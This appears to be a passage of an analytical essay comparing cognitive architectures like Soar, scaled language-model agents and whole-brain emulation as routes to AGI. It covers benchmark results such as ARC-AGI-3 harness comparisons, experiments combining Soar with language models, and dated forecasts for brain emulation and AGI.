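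Sutton also argues that what people know about space, objects and one another is endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity.

This is a strong objection to TacAir-Soar, whose 8,000 rules for military flying did not prepare it for any other job. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* that cognitive architectures became less popular among AI researchers for similar reasons, because the systems needed many hand-written rules and worked only where people could describe the world in logical terms. The objection is weaker against Soar's fixed part. Chunking, for example, contains no facts about space or objects, so Soar's developers could fairly call it a meta-method, but after 40 years it has not captured common sense.

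### The case for designing memory and control

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Sumers and colleagues call it "stateless". If it is to work on a project for a week, software outside the model has to save its results, find the relevant ones later and put them back into its input. The software also has to determine when the model should stop thinking and act. Newell complained in 1973 that psychologists studied mental operations and neglected the control structure, and an architecture researcher could now make the same criticism of people who only make models larger.

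*Architectural Precedents for General Agents using Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from the Soar group, adds that different research traditions arrived at similar patterns of memory and processing somewhat independently. If so, the patterns may reflect what general agents need, and not just one laboratory's preferences. The traditions were not fully independent, however, because ACT-R and Soar both took production rules from Newell.

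Defenders of designed structure can also point out that learning at scale depends on design. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) notes that deep learning researchers gradually settled on a small set of building blocks, such as convolutional layers and transformers, and predicts that designers of language agents will do the same. It recommends starting from cognitive science and older AI algorithms, because researchers already know a lot about which designs suit which problems. It warns that people who let models invent their own designs could lose this knowledge and end up with agents that are harder to understand.

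A follower of Sutton can accept the transformer with few concessions. It assumes very little about the world, and developers kept it because it improved as they added data and computation. By that standard, a designed memory is acceptable if it also improves with scale, but it is a mistake if it limits what the model can learn.

Whole-brain emulation would copy both the brain structure that evolution produced and whatever the person had learned, without having to separate the two, so it fits neither approach. Evolution was a search on an enormous scale, so Sutton could count the brain as a success for the kind of method he favors. But copying a brain also means building in the contents of a mind, which he advises against.

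AIXI is the extreme case of learning without designed structure, since it has no separate parts for memory, language or vision. But a designer with limited computation has to add some structure, even when starting from AIXI. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, approximates AIXI with a fixed memory and planning horizon.

### Language models on long tasks and unfamiliar games

Language models now provide much of the best evidence for Sutton's view, including the 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues report. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, and nobody wrote a set of rules for the proof or the game.

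A sceptic could reply that the models had been trained on a great deal of text about mathematics and Pokémon. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests them on unfamiliar turn-based games instead. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates the average tester's score at 48 per cent on the public games.

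GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the benchmark. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions. Under more favourable conditions, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes, which recorded objects, their positions, the rules connecting them and the exact order of its planned moves. This looks rather like the symbolic working memory of a Soar agent, but nobody designed it, and Astra developed it during play. In a separate set-up called PRO-LONG, where Astra could run code, it wrote its own planners and search programs. For one maze game with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and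 for predicting patrols.

These are very good results for learning at scale, but they have clear limits. ARC Prize says it is not claiming Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Astra's notes also last only for the game it is playing, so the benchmark measures how fast a model can learn something new, but not whether it can still use the lesson months later.

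Language-model agents are still weak at lasting learning. Developers can retrain a model's weights on new experience, but Sumers and colleagues describe this as costly, so developers usually do it on a set schedule. Saving notes and programs is cheaper. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) reports that what an agent learns is often scattered across the model's behaviour, its saved files and decisions made during a single run, so another agent may have to rediscover the same strategies with considerable effort.

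### One model, two harnesses

A model's harness is the software around it that passes it observations, carries out its actions and determines which parts of the past it receives. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

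| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

Astra had the best score on both harnesses, with 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

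OpenAI had found a smaller effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It still had its past moves and brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support this finding.

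The same explanation may account for an odd result in the table, where Astra did twice as well on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A model that does not reason privately may put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not test this explanation.

The comparison is good evidence that designed structure matters. Astra's weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from software that people wrote to manage its memory. Even the maximum amount of reasoning did not make up for worse memory.

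But the result does not show that Astra needs anything like Soar. Neither harness has production rules, operators, substates or chunking. The adapter also preserves reasoning that outsiders cannot read, whereas a Soar programmer can inspect everything in working memory. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, so the Standard harness removed memory that Astra had learned to rely on, which is different from adding a new architecture to a model that had never used one. To test Soar, researchers would have to run a Soar agent on the same games, or put Astra inside Soar and compare it with Astra using the adapter.

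### Language models as teachers for Soar

Soar's developers have long wanted it to have better language abilities. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* described Instructo-Soar, a 1990s agent that learned from instructions, and concluded that practical versions would need to understand language better. Language models offer that understanding, along with some of the common sense that Soar lacks.

In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (2022), Kirk, Wray and colleagues gave a simulated office robot running on Soar several sources of knowledge for learning a new task: its surroundings, its own search, a human instructor and the language model GPT-3. GPT-3's suggestions often did not suit the robot, so a person had to correct many of them.

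*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) describes STARS, a method in which the agent itself does most of the correcting. Suppose the robot sees a mug in a dish rack and has not learned where it belongs. The agent prompts GPT-3 for a description of the goal and collects several likely answers. It then simulates using each one to check that it can interpret every word, see every object mentioned and grasp whatever it has to move. If an answer fails, the agent sends the model the reason, for example "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and requests another. GPT-4 chooses among the answers that pass. The agent then plans how to reach the chosen goal and stores what it learned for next time.

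| Task | Objects | Ordinary prompting | With checking and repair | With GPT-4 also choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Organise an office | 12 | 35.7% | 64.3% | 92.9% |

The percentages are the shares of goals the robot achieved without help. The checks were necessary because over 70 per cent of the model's answers for the kitchen were unusable, as were 58 per cent for the groceries and 85 per cent for the office. Most of the remaining failures in the kitchen happened because the agent could not tell clean dishes from dirty ones. When the researchers told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, the kitchen score rose to 92.5 per cent.

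If a person answered yes or no to the proposed goals, all three scores could rise to 100 per cent. For the kitchen, this took 127 words of instruction, compared with 403 under ordinary prompting. When the robot got the same task again, it completed it without consulting the language model or asking for more help. This kind of lasting learning is difficult for language models, though the test repeated each task only once.

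Kirk and colleagues therefore have good evidence that an agent's own knowledge can filter out a language model's mistakes. It is less clear how much the filter would add today, because GPT-3 was already old in 2024 and a current model might detect from a picture that the kitchen has no cabinet. The experiment also ran in simulation and did not compare STARS with other robot systems on the same tasks.

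### Letting a language model write Soar's rules

A language model could also do the programmer's job. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used one to translate a class of problems from ordinary English into a partly formal description that an existing reasoning system could use. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete sets of Soar rules.

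The system uses two language models in a loop. A generator writes rules from an English description of the problem, using a library of Soar documentation and examples. Soar runs the rules, and a critic studies the record of the run and suggests improvements for the generator's next attempt. The library also stores the best rules so far as examples for later attempts.

The test consisted of 100 versions of the water-jug puzzle, with different jug sizes and targets. The best possible solutions took about eight decision cycles on average.

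| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average cycles for solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules written by hand | 84% | 27,019 |
| Either language model, with no example | 0% | None solved |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen, with one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 14.1 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen | 91% | 15.8 |

The hand-written rules were a weak baseline for the claim of solutions more than 1,000 times shorter, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately left them basic and unoptimised. Soar's own tutorial shows how to add planning and chunking, after which the agent can solve the classic water-jug puzzle in four decisions. NL2GenSym also started with the basic rules as a working example, and its library included planning and learning code for the water-jug puzzle, so the language models were mostly improving a program that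 already worked.

The success rates are also less striking. NL2GenSym solved more puzzles overall than the basic rules, but only because it did better on the 30 hardest. It solved 23 of these with Gemini and 26 with Qwen, while the basic rules solved only 14 within the limit of 500,000 cycles. The basic rules solved all 70 of the other puzzles, and NL2GenSym solved 63 with Gemini and 65 with Qwen.

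For jugs of seven and nine litres and a target of one litre, the loop produced rules that predict the result of each move and avoid returning to an earlier state. These rules needed 17.5 cycles on average, compared with a minimum of 13. The starting rules did not include avoiding earlier states, but it is a standard technique that Soar's programmers already knew and that the tutorial also uses.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points, so feedback from real runs clearly helped. They also argue that a good architecture can matter more than model size, because the small Gemini model with NL2GenSym beat the larger one given a single example. But that comparison changes both the model and the method, so to separate their effects, they would need to run the larger model with NL2GenSym and the smaller one without it. They acknowledge that the loop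 is expensive, that more rounds do not always improve the rules, and that results on a tidy puzzle may not carry over to real work.

### A transformer as one of Soar's memories

In both kinds of project, the language model stays the same while Soar learns. *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2023) suggested giving Soar a transformer that would keep learning from the agent's own experience. It would predict the next change in working memory, which could be a new perception, thought or action, instead of the next word.

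A transformer used as a memory could generalise in a way that Soar's existing memories cannot. An agent can retrieve exactly what it promised someone last week from episodic memory, but it could use the transformer to predict the kind of promise it would make in a situation it has never faced. The transformer could also alert the agent to unusual events or suggest useful facts without a deliberate search.

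The proposal includes no experiments, and Laird and colleagues list several obstacles. Ordinary transformers read a sequence of tokens, whereas Soar's working memory is a network in which many things change at once. A transformer that learns continuously may lose what it learned earlier, and it may get too little experience. At 20 snapshots a second, an agent would collect only 576,000 in an eight-hour day, many of them nearly identical. Developers train language models on vastly more text, often in repeated passes.

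As a fallback, the agent could rely on Soar's other memories during the day and retrain the transformer on its recorded experiences at night. This would be easier to build because it uses existing training methods. It would also be a compromise with Sutton's view, because people would design the memories and the schedule, and the transformer would learn what the experiences had in common.

### Language agents as cognitive architectures

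Other researchers start with the language model and organise an architecture around it. Sumers and colleagues justify this by comparing language models to production systems. A production rule can replace one string of symbols with another, and a language model can extend "I went to the" with "market" or "beach". The model therefore behaves like an enormous set of probabilistic rules learned from text. Their framework, CoALA, adds the components that architectures such as Soar put around their rules.

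| Part | In Soar | In a language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A network of symbols | Text and variables that the software keeps between calls |
| Episodic memory | Automatic snapshots | Records of past events |
| Semantic memory | Stored facts | Documents and the agent's own conclusions |
| Procedural memory | Production rules | The model's weights and the agent's code |
| Decisions | Propose, evaluate, select and apply an operator | Propose, evaluate, select and carry out an action |

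Some agents from 2023 already had several of these parts. Voyager, which plays *Minecraft*, writes programs for new skills and saves them for later. Reflexion examines its failures and records facts, for example that a kitchen has no dishwasher. But CoALA can also describe ReAct, an agent with no long-term memory, so an agent's fit with the framework is weak evidence of which parts it needs.

The comparison is more useful for finding gaps. Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that could change its own procedures for learning or making decisions, and warned that such changes could introduce bugs or let an agent depart from its designers' intentions. Two years later, *Architectural Precedents for General Agents using Large Language Models* identified two other abilities that language agents lacked. One is reconsidering a commitment when circumstances change, as Soar does when a rule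 stops matching. The other is compiling knowledge, or turning a long piece of reasoning into a single step, as Soar does through chunking. A designer could build either ability into a language agent, or a developer could try to train a model to have it.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

The best test would give the same language model months of connected work, with and without a cognitive architecture. Nobody appears to have run this test. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison uses one model but covers only separate games, while the Soar experiments use short tasks and older models.

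The length matters because short tasks don't show how well an agent chooses what to remember. Suppose an agent in a simulated office reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day. After 125 working days it has processed 12.5 million tokens, and a context of 175,000 tokens could hold only 1.4 per cent of them. If the agent relies on repeated summaries, it may lose a customer's complaint from the first week that explains a problem in the sixth month.

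Researchers could run four versions of this agent. The first would keep only its reasoning and summaries, as in the Provider Adapter harness. The second would add Soar-like memories, a fixed decision cycle and a way to compile its reasoning into skills. The third would get a blank disk on which it could build any memory system. The fourth would retrain its weights each night on the day's experience. All four should get the same tasks and the same total computation, including training. In the final month, the researchers would assign jobs that depend on events and skills from earlier months. They would also give these jobs to a fresh copy of the model to check that the jobs can't be done without that experience.

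A clear win for the second agent would show that designed structure helped that particular model. Sutton could still reply that the advantage would disappear with more computation, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with a stronger model. He would be right if the self-built memory or the nightly training caught up. If the designed version kept its lead across generations of models, architecture researchers would have the evidence they now lack. However, a model could easily become obsolete before a six-month trial ended. GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 results within weeks of OpenAI's July experiment.

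## When each route could deliver

Of the three routes, only emulation has a substantial literature of dated forecasts. Its supporters can extrapolate from trends in the number of neurons mapped, the cost per neuron and the number of cells that can be recorded at once. But their dates for emulating a human brain range from the late 2040s to about 2125, because some of the necessary steps have no trend to extrapolate from.

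### Dates for a human emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century if modelling neurons' electrical activity is enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. They based these dates largely on the growth of computing power, and that part of the forecast has held up well, but the data needed for the models have arrived much more slowly.

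*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) gives probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single date. The model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the future price of computing, calculates when emulation would become feasible, and repeats this many times. If emulation ever arrives, the model gives a 25 per cent chance that it arrives before 2047, 50 per cent before 2059 and 75 per cent before 2074. Sandberg assumed that the cost of computing would level off around 2040. If it keeps falling, very detailed emulations could become affordable sooner than his model implies.

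Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, objected that most forecasters consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation requires, so they may overlook the slowest one. That could be tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain, which *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) identifies as one of the two biggest uncertainties.

The most pessimistic dates come from neuroscientists in general. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in 2024 for *What are memories made of?*. The median participant expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median participant also gave a chance of about 40 per cent that a preserved brain's structure contains enough information for an emulation. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists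 contacted responded, so the sample may not represent the field. Because the survey was about how brains store memories, participants may have imagined an emulation that keeps a particular animal's memories.

Max Schons is much more optimistic. In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, he expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He admits that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would mean the late 2060s to the late 2090s. He expects the first emulations to be generic, combining data from many individuals, so they would not preserve anyone's personality.

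In May 2026 the Allen Institute also estimated three to eight years for emulating the fly and zebrafish, and called human emulation "likely a few decades away". The institute was describing the 2025 report that Schons led and Allen Institute researcher Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so these estimates don't independently support Schons.

| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | No date | One or two decades before a human | Before 2050, if electrical models are enough |
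| Sandberg, 2014 | No date | No date | Median 2059, if ever |
| Neuroscientists, surveyed 2024 | Worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or fish, 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Fly and fish, 2029 to 2034 | No date | A few decades away |

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey of people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Of the 46 people invited, 22 responded, and 14 of those expected emulation to be the first method of revival to become available. On average, the group gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. These figures include no dates, and they come from people with an obvious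 reason for optimism, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

### The arithmetic behind the late 2040s

Schons's estimate depends on two trends and one untested idea. The first trend is in recording living brains. To capture every spike, he wants to measure each neuron 200 times a second, which for a mouse means

70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements a second

and for a human about 17 trillion. According to Asimov Press, researchers have increased the rate 1,000-fold in 40 years, to about a million a second. A mouse would need a further increase of 14,000-fold. At the same pace, that would take

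40 × ln 14,000 / ln 1,000 ≈ 55 years

which means about 2080. A human brain would take until about 2120. Schons's own examples imply faster progress, from five cells measured 200 times a second to a million cells measured 20 times a second. That is a 20,000-fold increase, and extending it gives about 2050 for the mouse and 2080 for the human. But researchers may not be able to sustain either pace, because electrodes damage the tissue and light scatters before it reaches the deeper cells. In his longer guide, Schons says that recording a whole human brain could take centuries, if it is possible at all.

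The other trend is the cost of mapping a neuron's connections. It has fallen about 165-fold in 40 years for small animals, though a rodent neuron still costs around $1,000. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, researchers would have to reduce the cost to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. At the historical rate, starting from $1,000, this would take about 36 years for the mouse and 90 for the human:

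40 × ln 100 / ln 165 ≈ 36

40 × ln 100,000 / ln 165 ≈ 90

The resulting dates, around 2060 and 2115, are close to the neuroscientists' medians, although nothing suggests that the participants made this calculation.

Schons gets earlier dates by assuming that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, which would cut the cost of the first mouse connectome to a few hundred million dollars and of later ones to tens of millions. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, which he rounds to 1,000. This gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after it. These figures use today's equipment prices, so his total of tens of billions for the first human emulation must assume that equipment becomes considerably cheaper by the 2040s.

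Even with cheaper maps, modellers would still lack the recordings they need. Schons hopes to replace most of these with predictions based on the brain's anatomy and molecules. He calls this approach speculative, and there is no trend to project from because nobody has yet made it work for a whole brain. If it succeeds, whole-brain emulation is conceivable in the late 2040s with enough funding. Otherwise, emulation would have to wait until the much later dates projected from the recording trend, and it might never arrive.

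### The record of Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Neuroscientists have reason to distrust confident predictions of when whole-brain emulation will arrive. Henry Markram began the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. In 2009 he said publicly that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years, but none had been built by 2019. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 to pursue related goals, with about €1 billion over a decade.

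The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without an emulated human brain, and nobody has emulated a rodent's either. Schons cites a Blue Brain model with 4.2 million neurons as one of the project's achievements. That is about 2 per cent of the roughly 210 million neurons in a rat's brain. The model's builders also had to make assumptions about the wiring, because nobody had a rodent connectome. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data, but says several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

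He argues that conditions have changed since 2005, when researchers had no computational model of even a worm. They now have complete fly connectomes and several working prototypes. This is a good reply for insects, but mouse modellers still lack a connectome, as Markram did.

Schons's plan does have the advantage of an early test. Markram went straight to mammals, whereas Schons makes his later dates conditional on success with a fly or a fish. If nobody has convincingly emulated either animal by 2034, his dates for the mouse and the human should be later too.

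### Why AIXI and cognitive architectures have no dates

Neither AIXI nor cognitive architectures seems to have a forecasting literature like emulation's, though individual researchers may have guessed when one of them would lead to AGI. Researchers working on emulation can at least count the neurons left to map. AIXI is a definition that has been complete since 2000, and nobody knows how close an approximation must be to count as generally intelligent.

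The brute-force version, AIXItl, shows the difficulty. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate for spending on hardware and for computing power per dollar multiply to about 3.75-fold a year. Each extra bit of program length doubles the work, so AIXItl could handle programs about

log<sub>2</sub> 3.75 ≈ 1.9 bits

longer each year. This is a perfectly good trend, but it gives a date only if someone knows how long the shortest generally intelligent program is. If it took up just one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, AIXItl would need roughly 4,000 years to reach it. Any practical approximation will therefore depend on a better shortcut, and the growth of computing power does not reveal when someone will find one.

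Cognitive architectures offer even less of a trend to extrapolate. The number of rules in the largest Soar systems did not grow between 1997 and 2022, and more rules would not necessarily have made the systems more general. Ratings of an architecture's abilities are no better for this. Laird rated Soar's learning lower in 2022 than Newell had in 1990 because he applied a stricter standard, not because Soar had become worse.

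A design programme's past progress may look the same whether it is one idea away from success or taking entirely the wrong approach. If Soar lacks only a way to bootstrap itself, somebody could supply it next year, but if symbols and rules are the wrong foundation, another 40 years of steady work may not help.

### AGI by any method

Most forecasts of AGI by any method give earlier dates than forecasts of human emulation. In July 2026, the combined estimate of users on the forecasting website Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker standard consists of language tests, an exam and a video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a model car.

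*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a far more demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from different definitions of AGI.

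Human emulation would probably arrive first only if Schons's most hopeful date is right and other AI research takes as long as these experts expect. Even then, the first emulation might not count as an AGI under the institute's definition, because it would copy one person, and nobody outperforms most professionals in every occupation.

### How much AGI could speed up emulation

If AGI comes first, it could do much of the remaining work on emulation. AI tools such as PATHFINDER already save proofreading time, but Schons, in Asimov Press, doubts that such gains would multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit how fast technicians can prepare tissue, and much of the skill takes years of hands-on practice.

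According to one 2026 estimate, even a superintelligent AI that started immediately with about $10 billion would need around six months to emulate a human brain if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. The AI would first have to discover the rules by which synapses change. It could do this by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and then examining their molecules, but the neurons take one to three months to mature. It would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse to check that it was measuring the right things. Preparing a human brain for scanning would take several more weeks, and imaging it within a year would require about 16,000 fast microscopes.

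The AI could avoid some experiments by simulating molecules, although with current methods each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a physical one. Testing would be harder to speed up. To find out whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze for as long as a living one, researchers have to wait for the living mouse to forget. Evidence of normal memory over six months would take at least six months for this test alone, so one year looks like a minimum.

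Even several years would be short compared with forecasts of how long human researchers would take to achieve emulation. If AGI arrived in 2032 and quickly led to superintelligence, a human emulation might follow in the mid-2030s, some 90 years before the neuroscientists' median. Forecasts that extend the trends in microscopes and neurons without considering AGI could therefore be far too pessimistic.

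But emulation would no longer be a route to AGI, because AGI would already exist. Emulations would also be expensive. Schons estimates that even a human brain model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips. At $2 per chip per hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour. If it thought five times as fast as a person, each hour's worth of human thinking would still cost $8,000, far more than hiring a person. Emulation might still arrive before AGI if governments banned other work on advanced AI until emulation caught up.

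### Would brain research produce AI first?

Partial knowledge of the brain could also lead to a different kind of AI before anyone completes an emulation. Bostrom expected this in 2014, and some opponents of emulation research now consider it a reason not to do the research. They argue that researchers will solve some parts of the problem long before others, and that AI developers will use whatever works. Someone who could emulate a mouse's cortex, for example, might enlarge the model and train it on other tasks instead of waiting for an emulation of a human brain.

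The argument is most convincing for learning. Emulation researchers cannot turn a static copy of a brain into an AGI without the brain's rules for lasting learning. Language models also lack such rules, so AI developers could immediately use the discovery that emulation researchers need most.

Opponents also point to how emulation researchers plan to fill gaps in their data. If they train a model until it performs well, as researchers did with the fly's visual system, they may get a useful system well before they get a faithful emulation. It is easier to reward a network for doing a task than for doing it exactly as a brain would.

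Supporters of brain mapping reply that different kinds of research carry different risks. They think the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and that small studies have already measured most of what a larger map would show about it. A complete map would show more about the thousands of small groups of neurons behind innate drives such as loneliness or compassion. That knowledge might help people give an AI humane motives without making it much more capable. This is a reasonable defence of mapping, but not of a full emulation project, which would also have to find the learning rules.

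Another reply is that copying a piece of cortex does not explain how it works. AI developers can inspect every number inside a language model and still do not fully understand it, so the copied cortex might be just as obscure. But developers improve language models without fully understanding them, and they could try the same with the cortex.

Timing weakens the opponents' case more. Schons does not expect even a mouse emulation until the 2030s, and by then AI developers may have built AGI without help from neuroscience. Brain research is likely to make a large difference to AI only if language models stall before they reach general intelligence, or if governments restrict their development but let brain research continue.
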